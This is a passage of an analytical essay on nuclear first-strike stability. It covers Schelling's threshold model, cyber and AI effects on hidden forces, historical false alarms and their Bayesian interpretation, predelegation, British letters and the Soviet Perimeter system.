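A simpler game shows what determines the switch. Striking first costs a state *a*. If the rival strikes first, the cost is *b*, which is larger. If both wait, neither pays anything. A state that believes the rival will attack with probability *p* expects to lose *pb* by waiting and *a* by striking, so it should strike when

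$$p > \frac{a}{b}$$

This is a special case of a formula in one of Schelling's footnotes, which weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from waiting by mistake.

Suppose the rival has 100 missiles and each does one unit of damage, so *b* is 100. If a first strike would destroy 40 of them on the ground, *a* is 60 and the state should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If a first strike would destroy 70, *a* is 30 and the threshold falls to 30%. If the rival keeps its missiles where a first strike would destroy only 5, the threshold is 95%. When a first strike would destroy nothing, *a* equals *b* and the state has no reason to go first, even if it is certain of an attack. For peace, this threshold should be as high as possible, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack should be low.

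A new weapon can therefore cause a war even if neither government's goals change. If each side puts its chance of being attacked at 35%, both wait when *a* is 60 and strike when *a* is 30.

The advantage also endangers the side that holds it. Suppose only one state can destroy its rival's missiles on the ground, giving it a threshold of 30% while the rival's is 95%. At 35%, the first state strikes. The rival foresees this, becomes certain of an attack, and tries to strike first. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who do not quite trust each other, so each puts a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise a rival, or by paying to improve the rival's protection.

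The model assumes that peace brings no losses. If peace brings a loss of *c*, as Wohlstetter warned it might in a crisis, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). With *c* at 20, the threshold drops from 60% to 50% in the first example and from 30% to 12.5% in the second. The model also leaves out the length of a crisis. Over a long one, a small daily risk of attack can add up to more than the threshold.

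The model also allows only two actions, whereas real governments can disperse their forces, negotiate, or wait for a warning and then fire. Leaders may find starting a nuclear war abhorrent, which adds to *a* and could push it above *b*. Above all, nobody can measure *p*. A leader who becomes convinced that war is inevitable has in effect set it at 100%, and will strike for even a slight advantage.

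### What makes going first more attractive

Accurate weapons aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces, known as counterforce weapons, directly reduce *a*. Weapons that can hit only cities do not reduce it, because destroying a city leaves intact the missiles that would be used to retaliate. Schelling drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the weapons most destructive to people give their owner no reason to strike first.

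He also showed that disarmament can make a first strike easier. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If both sides have 200, an attacker can fire one at each target and leave about 100. If both have 400, the attacker would need about 800 to leave that few, twice as many as it has. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared the outcome of striking first with the outcome of waiting and risking an enemy strike. It concluded that the types of weapon and their basing matter more than the total number, and that cuts alone might make a first strike more likely. It found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time.

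Missile defence can lower the threshold because it stops a larger share of the retaliation when a first strike has already destroyed some of the rival's missiles. Suppose again that the rival has 100 missiles, and that the would-be attacker has 20 interceptors that each stop one missile. If the rival strikes first, 80 get through. If the attacker goes first and destroys 70 on the ground, only 10 of the remaining 30 get through. The threshold falls from 30% to 12.5%. With two interceptors, it would fall only to about 29% (28 out of 98). Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, likewise found that the superpowers could defend against accidental launches and small attacks from third countries without undermining stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level of defence.

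Decapitation, an attack on the enemy's leadership, can further reduce *a*. If it has an even chance of preventing any retaliation, it halves the expected losses from striking first. Schneider (2026) argues that the layout of a command network affects the temptation to try this. Highly centralised nodes make a network efficient, but they also give an enemy a few targets worth attacking, and so create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

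A recent war has made decapitation look easier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes how American and Israeli bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security cabinet, and credits AI-powered intelligence. The article doesn't show how much AI contributed compared with agents, intercepts and aircraft, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even so, leaders elsewhere may now think they are less likely to survive a first strike.

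### Operations left of launch

American officials call operations that stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because they come to the left of the launch on a timeline. The means include cyber attack, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the phrase to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, who were looking for cheaper ways to defend the country than interceptors alone. In 2019, a Trump administration review made attack operations a third part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and hardened sites. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

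Destroying a missile that is minutes from launch protects the people it would have hit, but the same bomber or computer program could also destroy it when no launch is imminent. The target state cannot tell from the capability which use its owner intends. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American missile shield programme Golden Dome, has said that "left of launch counterattacks" will be a core component of it. Russia and China responded in a joint statement that the project ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons.

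Such operations also force a government to act on a prediction. Rhombus Power, an American company that reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client, made about 32,000 predictions with one of its AI products in 2023. About 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate, well above a threshold of 60%. But most of those predictions concerned ordinary events. Nuclear attacks are so rare that the probability of a predicted one being real could be far lower than 78%.

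### What players did with a cyber weapon

No state has publicly had to decide whether to disable a nuclear rival's command system in a crisis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied that decision in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) through wargames with 580 players in 115 teams, held at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

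The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Other teams faced both conditions or neither.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
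| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most willing to strike if fear of losing one's forces were the main danger, but 48% of their players in the second scenario said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and some doubted that their weapons would work. In terms of the threshold, players responded more to a lower *a* than to a higher *p*.

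The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. Of 43 teams whose plans for the second scenario included a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Players had read almost identical descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability, yet they tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Because the exploit is temporary, its owner may lose the advantage by waiting, which adds pressure to act.

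These percentages rest on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is about six teams and 11% about three, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be against a network with many backups. Teams wrote plans without facing an opponent, and only 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The games are better evidence that people find such a weapon tempting than of how often a real cabinet would go on to nuclear war.

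### Could AI find the hidden forces?

Submarines and mobile launchers discourage a first strike because an attacker does not know where to aim. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that AI able to track these forces continuously could erode confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to pre-empt. The New Republic quoted his warning from an article he wrote for the Arms Control Association.

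In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, two former American officials disagreed about how soon submarines could become easy to find. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thinks the United States cannot count on hiding its submarines over the next five to ten years, because AI will need much less signal to pick them out of the noise. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, does not think submarines are close to losing their ability to hide. But he said even a 10% increase in the risk to them could change how the United States deploys its forces.

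Physics limits McGuire's argument. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and a quiet one may make less noise than the sea around it. Software can extract a faint signal from a recording only if a sensor was close enough to pick it up. A breakthrough would therefore need better AI and either many sensors or a new way to detect a submarine's wake or magnetic field. Navies keep their detection ranges secret, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

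An attacker would also have to find nearly every submarine at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of locating and destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is about 35%. If one surviving submarine could do the full 100 units of damage, *a* is about 65 and the threshold is about 65%. If the chance for each submarine rises to 98%, the threshold drops to about 18%. Once detection is already very good, a small improvement could therefore lower the threshold a great deal.

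Mobile missiles are easier to see but hard to hit. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could be anywhere the roads allow within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Vaddi said the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons for one launcher if its information was out of date. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could strike much faster, but it and the sensors guiding it would have to survive in the enemy's airspace.

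The defender can also use AI to plan movements, place decoys and learn which signals reveal its forces. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even tracking by a superintelligence. They add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead.

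It is unclear whether such fears would change behaviour. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from 2023 in which experienced national security officials and experts were given different information about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the games varied AI across the rival's whole national security system, and players might have worried more about a specific report that the rival had found their submarines.

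For now, a simultaneous strike on a large, dispersed force looks much harder than the warnings about AI suggest. States with few submarines or launchers have more reason to worry, because an attacker would have to destroy fewer targets.

### From fear to automatic retaliation

A government that fears for its forces has alternatives to striking first. Launch on warning is meant to fire them before the enemy destroys them, while predelegation or an automated launch system is meant to ensure that they fire even after the government has lost contact with them. Each option reduces what the rival could gain from a first strike. If the rival then expects retaliation to cause 90 units of damage instead of 30, its threshold for striking first rises from 30% to 90%, which also reduces the government's own need to pre-empt.

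But automation also increases the risk of firing by mistake. If, in another invented example, it raises that risk from 1% to 3% a year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten years rises from about 10% to 26%. The rival faces this danger in calm periods as well as crises.

Several teams in the wargames by Schneider and colleagues planned to protect their deterrent from cyber attack by delegating or automating launch authority, and some wanted the neighbouring state to know. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded, even without a nuclear attack. Many teams that had a cyber exploit used it because they considered it covert and less escalatory than bombing. If one of these teams had used its exploit against a team with such retaliation orders, it could have started a nuclear war.

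Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated decisions might appeal most to weaker states whose position is worsening. McGuire instead thinks Russia has Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leadership is lost, because its leaders do not trust their own people to fire.

A state can also make its command system harder to disable without giving up control of the launch decision. Schneider and colleagues recommend fewer central hubs and more routes between the people who give orders and the forces that carry them out. An attacker would then be less sure that a cyber weapon would work, and in their wargame uncertainty made players more cautious. Under Schelling's padlock argument, even a rival might gain by helping to pay for these changes. But Schneider expects complexity to increase the risk of accidental nuclear use, so the new network would have to stay simple enough to understand.

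## Warning, false alarms and the minutes left to decide

A warning network too complex for its operators to understand fully can also report attacks that are not happening. Whether a false report leads to a launch depends on how quickly people can show it is false, and they have at most half an hour.

### The clock

Infrared satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, almost all of its 30-minute flight, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on false alarms. Radars detect the missile only after it rises above their horizon, and those the United States built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. Radars of that decade gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired by submarines near the coast.

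The defender can't use the last minutes of the enemy missiles' flight to decide, because its own missiles must leave their silos before the warheads arrive. In 1975, RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarine-launched ones. RAND's figure is presumably longer than NTI's two minutes because it includes sending the order and the missile's climb.

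The table roughly estimates the time left to decide by subtraction. It assumes that satellites report a launch three minutes after liftoff and that a submarine-launched missile flies for 15 minutes.

| Minutes | Land-based missile, satellites only | Land-based missile, after radar confirms | Submarine missile, satellites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From warning to impact | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| To send the order and launch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
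| Left to assess, brief and decide | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes of the time in the bottom row to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Even the 20 minutes in the first column may be too generous. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts while the land-based missiles were still in flight.

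In 1961 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough time for the United States to assess a warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch its alert bombers and some of its missiles. Soviet leaders had reason to be less confident in the early 1980s. Their sensors could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but the Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

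### Fire on warning or ride it out

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead lands. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), it requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the commanders of the forces. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, became the best-known critic of the practice. American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, but Blair found that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for some confirmation.

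The alternative is to *ride out* the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. This gives leaders hours or days instead of minutes, and they no longer have to wonder whether the attack is real. But it requires a second-strike capability, and the state must accept losing most of its missiles in fixed silos.

Those silos are the main reason for keeping the option to fire early. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of launch on warning made an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". Later, as President Carter's secretary of defense, he supported adding launch under attack to the war plan. In a directive, President Reagan said the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response.

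A launch-on-warning policy, like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, can deter without a firm intention to fire, but only if there is a real chance of launch. Crews must therefore train to launch quickly and missiles must stand ready, which also makes a mistaken launch possible. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

Several officials inside the government objected to launch on warning. According to one witness, a furious McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In 1979 William Odom, a military officer on Carter's White House staff, wrote that the sensors were not good enough to show that the missile fields were under attack. He added that the launched missiles would hit empty Soviet silos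 and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both criticised the high alert level, but neither changed it.

There is less evidence about Russia. Soviet planners seem at first to have ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor. Blair argued that it became central to their posture once the sensors improved. The National Security Archive reads remarks President Putin made in 2018 as strong evidence that Russia still plans to launch on warning.

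### How much an alarm proves

An officer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the sensor's quality and on the *base rate*, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, or about one every 11 years. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack in any hour is 1 in 10 million. In a billion such hours, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

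In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 10,000 an hour, or roughly 1 in 60 over a week. A billion such hours would contain 100,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99,000, and still about 10,000 false alarms. Now 91% of the alarms would be real. If *p* is the prior chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general result:

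$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The sensor and the screen display are the same in both cases, and only *p* differs. A leader who wrongly believes that the country is in a severe crisis will treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as if it had a 91% chance.

The real false-alarm rate was once much higher than in this example. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America, about two a week. Four of these led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None reached the "missile attack conference", which includes the president. Four in 18 months is about one every 3,300 hours, 30 times the example's rate. At that rate, an alarm during a crisis would be real only about 25% of the time. But the four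 were not equally alarming. In one, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and in another, the Soviet Union really had launched four missiles, for training.

### A second sensor

Adding a second sensor of the same quality that detects a different physical effect greatly changes the result. If its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But the chance that at least one of them misses a real attack roughly doubles, to 2%.

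Whether the sensors fail independently matters more here than the quality of either one. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sensors, a false double alarm occurs once in a million hours instead of once in 10 billion. If every false alarm comes from a shared fault, the second sensor adds no protection against them.

| What officers see | Chance of a real attack, calm | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
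|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| Two alarms, one false alarm in ten shared | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, every false alarm shared | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, a working second sensor silent | 0.01% | 9% |

If the second sensor detects nothing, that is strong evidence too, and it cuts the crisis figure from 91% to 9%. But a radar's failure to detect missiles counts as evidence only once they should have come into its view. Waiting until then reduces the time to assess, brief and decide from 20 minutes to eight, as calculated earlier.

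### The price of each error

Schelling's comparison of the losses from attacking by mistake and from waiting by mistake also applies to a launch on warning. Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real, given everything the officers have seen, *F* the loss from firing when there is no attack, and *W* the extra loss from waiting when there is one. Firing is worth it only if (1 − *q*)*F* is less than *qW*, or

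$$q > \frac{F}{F+W}$$

*W* covers only the harm that riding out the attack adds, mainly the loss of missiles in silos and perhaps of the ability to order retaliation, because the incoming missiles will land whatever the state does. *F* is close to the full harm of a nuclear war, because the other side would probably answer a mistaken attack with a real one. If *F* is 990 and *W* is 10, the threshold is 99%, and a single alarm would not meet it even in the crisis. If the state has no submarines and would be helpless after losing its silos, *W* might be 500. The threshold would then be 66%, and the single crisis alarm would be enough. Firing on warning is therefore most tempting for states whose forces are easiest to destroy.

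The inequality applies once an alarm has sounded, so it leaves out deterrence, which is the main argument for having the option. Suppose, very generously, that the option prevents every attack that would otherwise happen in calm times, about one every 1,100 years, and that a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack. With one sensor and a false alarm every 11 years, leaders would have to recognise at least 99 of every 100 false alarms as false for the option to do no more harm than good.

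If two sensors were fully independent, both would give a false alarm at the same time about once in a million years, and launch on warning would seem to carry little risk. If one false alarm in ten appears on both sensors, a false double alarm comes about once in 114 years, and leaders would have to recognize nine out of ten of them as false. The case for launch on warning therefore depends heavily on how often a single fault can cause false alarms throughout the system, and the history of false alarms offers some evidence.

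### Five false alarms

In October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar judges distance by how long its pulse takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent more pulses, so the late echo can look like a newer pulse returning from something much nearer. Officers soon realized the report was false. Popular accounts add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack unlikely even before considering the radar data (a low base rate).

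On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not look like a local fault, because it matched the pattern of an all-out strike and appeared at more than one command centre. But the other centres were displaying NORAD's own output, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack.

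The documents suggest that software for testing the computers with a simulated attack somehow fed into the live display, although people often say that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money. It later got an off-site test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

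In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Brown's explanation to the White House. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars detected nothing either, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

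Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He wrote within two weeks of the alarm and could question those involved, but he also wanted to reassure the president. In a famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The story comes second-hand from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, and is now in doubt.

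The next serious failure began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC sent its alert crews to their bombers to start the engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

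Officers had reason to disbelieve the display because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because it was still following the procedure for the conference. Three days later, the alarm recurred while NORAD was looking for the fault. NORAD then stopped using the attack format for line tests and installed a screen showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

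Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the data at every step. The GAO's auditors wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thought officials were too ready to blame cheap chips and individual mistakes. He argued that commanders might have launched the bombers or done something worse if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert, put their own forces on alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

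On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at its command centre near Moscow, judged the reports false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had found nothing after several minutes. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellites. Engineers addressed the problem by checking the data against a satellite in a different orbit.

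Blair considered this the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, because the Soviet system was then geared to expect an attack. But Petrov could not launch missiles himself. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors could still have noticed that it showed only a few missiles and that the radars had detected none. We can only guess whether they would have done so in that tense autumn. Accounts of what Petrov told them that night also conflict.

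The fifth alarm came in January 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The radar had worked correctly. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some writers consider this the nearest miss of all because the alarm reached a head of state. Sceptics doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to a launch decision, given that there was only one rocket and relations with Washington were friendly.

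These cases are among the best documented, but the list is incomplete. In 1985, GAO auditors found that NORAD's false reports "have not stopped", and many later records remain secret.

### Better software and saved minutes

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes what AI might add to early warning. It could judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, compare a heat signature with those of known launches, and spot readings that suggest a broken sensor. In calm times, almost all the benefit comes from fewer false alarms. In the invented example, cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that a calm-time alarm is real from 1% to 9%, while improving detection from 99% to 99.9% would leave it at 1%.

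To reach the 99% threshold in calm times, a single sensor would have to produce no more than one false alarm per billion hours, or about one every 114,000 years. Nobody could confirm that rate by running the system. Engineers could simulate billions of hours, but a simulation contains only the faults someone thought to include, and machine learning adds its own failures.

A better classifier would also have helped in only some of the five cases. It might have recognised the moon, the sunlight on the clouds and perhaps the research rocket. It would not have prevented the chip error, because the chip corrupted messages after the analysis was complete. It would probably have accepted the 1979 test data, which simulated a real attack. A program that compared NORAD's display with the sensor data could have caught both errors, but officers made that comparison themselves within minutes.

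Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine many sensor feeds, reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. But combining the feeds could remove the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers at SAC could compare raw sensor data with NORAD's processed version because the two arrived separately. If one program merges every feed, an error in that program will affect every screen that shows the result, and the screens' agreement will look like confirmation. To keep the safeguard, officers would still need to see the separate feeds and have time to compare them.

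A faster summary might provide some of that time. If it saves three minutes and the president's deadline stays the same, the decision can wait three minutes longer. In the crisis example, the estimated chance of a real attack could then fall from 91% to 9% if the radar detects no missiles. But software cannot make a missile rise above the radar's horizon any sooner, so if officers brief the president three minutes earlier and the president then decides earlier, the decision rests on less evidence than before.

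Both uses of the time have support. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to lengthen the president's decision time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. According to Saltini and colleagues, STRATCOM sees AI partly as a way to decide faster. A faster decision could still be careful if the summary saved the president from sorting through irrelevant data.

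The history of the warning satellites gives some reason for pessimism. They increased the warning of a missile attack from about 15 minutes to as much as 30. Leaders could have used the extra time to wait for better evidence, but the satellites instead made launch on warning more practical, and crews were training for it by the time the satellites became operational. The general who clashed with McNamara had argued for building such satellites because they would make launch on warning possible. The satellites also helped officers dismiss the alarm of 1979, so not all of the extra warning went toward launching sooner. A rule against recommending a launch until the radars have had time to report would reserve saved minutes for checking, but if the attack were real, leaders would have less time to decide.

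## Arrangements for retaliation after the leadership is lost

A leader who waits for radar to confirm an attack may be killed before the confirmation arrives. Waiting is easier to accept if the state can retaliate without the leader. To do that, it needs a way to get the order to the weapons, and either a surviving person with the authority to decide or a decision the leader has already made. Legal succession supplies part of this. If the president dies, American law passes the office to the vice president and then down a long list of officials. But one strike on Washington could kill most of them, and the weapons would have to survive while the rest worked out who was president.

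### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower began to predelegate authority over nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, starting with air defence, according to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers. *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, a 1956 policy statement reproduced by Wellerstein (2020), left the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance". In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) disclosed that these instructions were in force during the most dangerous confrontations of the early 1960s.

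Later instructions required retaliation rather than only permitting it. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even a conventional or accidental one. Retaliation under these orders would have been near-automatic, though carried out by officers rather than machines. The orders had been in place for several years when President Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

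Predelegation makes decapitation harder but gives more people the power to start a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven commanders have the authority to launch and each has an even chance of surviving an attack on the leadership. The chance that at least one survives is over 99%. But if each commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly concluding that the conditions for launch are met, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 7%.

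It is unclear how much of this authority remains. In 1998 the White House would not comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Letters and rockets

Britain uses sealed letters. By most accounts, a new prime minister writes the same instructions by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The crew keeps the letter in a safe and opens it only if the officers conclude, after a series of checks, that the British government no longer exists. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

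A letter can deter an attack whatever it says, because the attacker does not know its contents. An attacker who thinks half of all prime ministers would order retaliation will put the chance of such an order at 50%, far above the 1% or 20% needed in the earlier examples. A prime minister who finds retaliation pointless can write "do not fire" without weakening the deterrent, provided nobody finds out. The letter also leaves the commander plenty of time, because a submarine can remain hidden for weeks while its officers listen for any sign of a surviving government.

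The American transmitter missiles, which the Air Force kept until 1991, replaced part of the communication network but left the decision to retaliate to a person. They were meant for use if someone was alive to give the order but the radio network had failed. A crew would record the order and launch the missile, which would broadcast the recording to forces within its line of sight.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

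The Soviet Union combined command rockets with sensors and a transfer of launch authority in a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand. Accounts of when it entered service range from 1984 to 1986. The journalist Nicholas Thompson drew on long interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped develop it, for a 2009 article in *Wired*. Yarynich described this sequence:

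1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects one, it checks whether any communication link to the war room of the General Staff still works.
4. If a link works and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Its designers assumed that someone who could order retaliation would still be alive.
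5. If all the links are dead, launch authority passes directly to the people on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. If they decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets that fly across the country and transmit the order to the surviving missiles.

Soviet engineers set aside ten command rockets for Perimeter's flight tests and stopped after seven launches, according to Missilery.info, a website on Soviet missiles. During the tests, three types of intercontinental missile, fitted with extra antennas and new receivers, lifted off from operational sites on orders from a command rocket in flight. The American transmitter rocket sent its order to crews, who still had to act on it, whereas Perimeter's could launch the missiles directly. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the rocket forces can ensure a launch even if the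 personnel at the missile units are dead.

Perimeter backs up Kazbek, the ordinary command system, which is vulnerable to a decapitation strike. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and Ryabikhin writes that a launch requires codes from at least two of them. This rule guards against one reckless leader but makes retaliation harder after an attack. If each of the three independently had a 30% chance of surviving (an invented figure), there would be about a 22% chance that at least two survived, compared with 66% for at least one. All three work mainly in Moscow, so they might well die together.

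Requiring both an explosion and a loss of communications protects against many false alarms. A faulty warning satellite, for example, could not satisfy either condition. But a single nuclear bomb in Moscow, set off by terrorists or a third country, could meet both by registering on the sensors and cutting the links, and the sensors would not show who was responsible. A RAND study of how Russia and the United States could enter a nuclear war inadvertently includes a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of its three main scenarios.

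### Whether it was ever fully automatic

Without the officers in the bunker, Perimeter would be an automated launch system. In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave American interviewers conflicting answers about whether the officers were really there.

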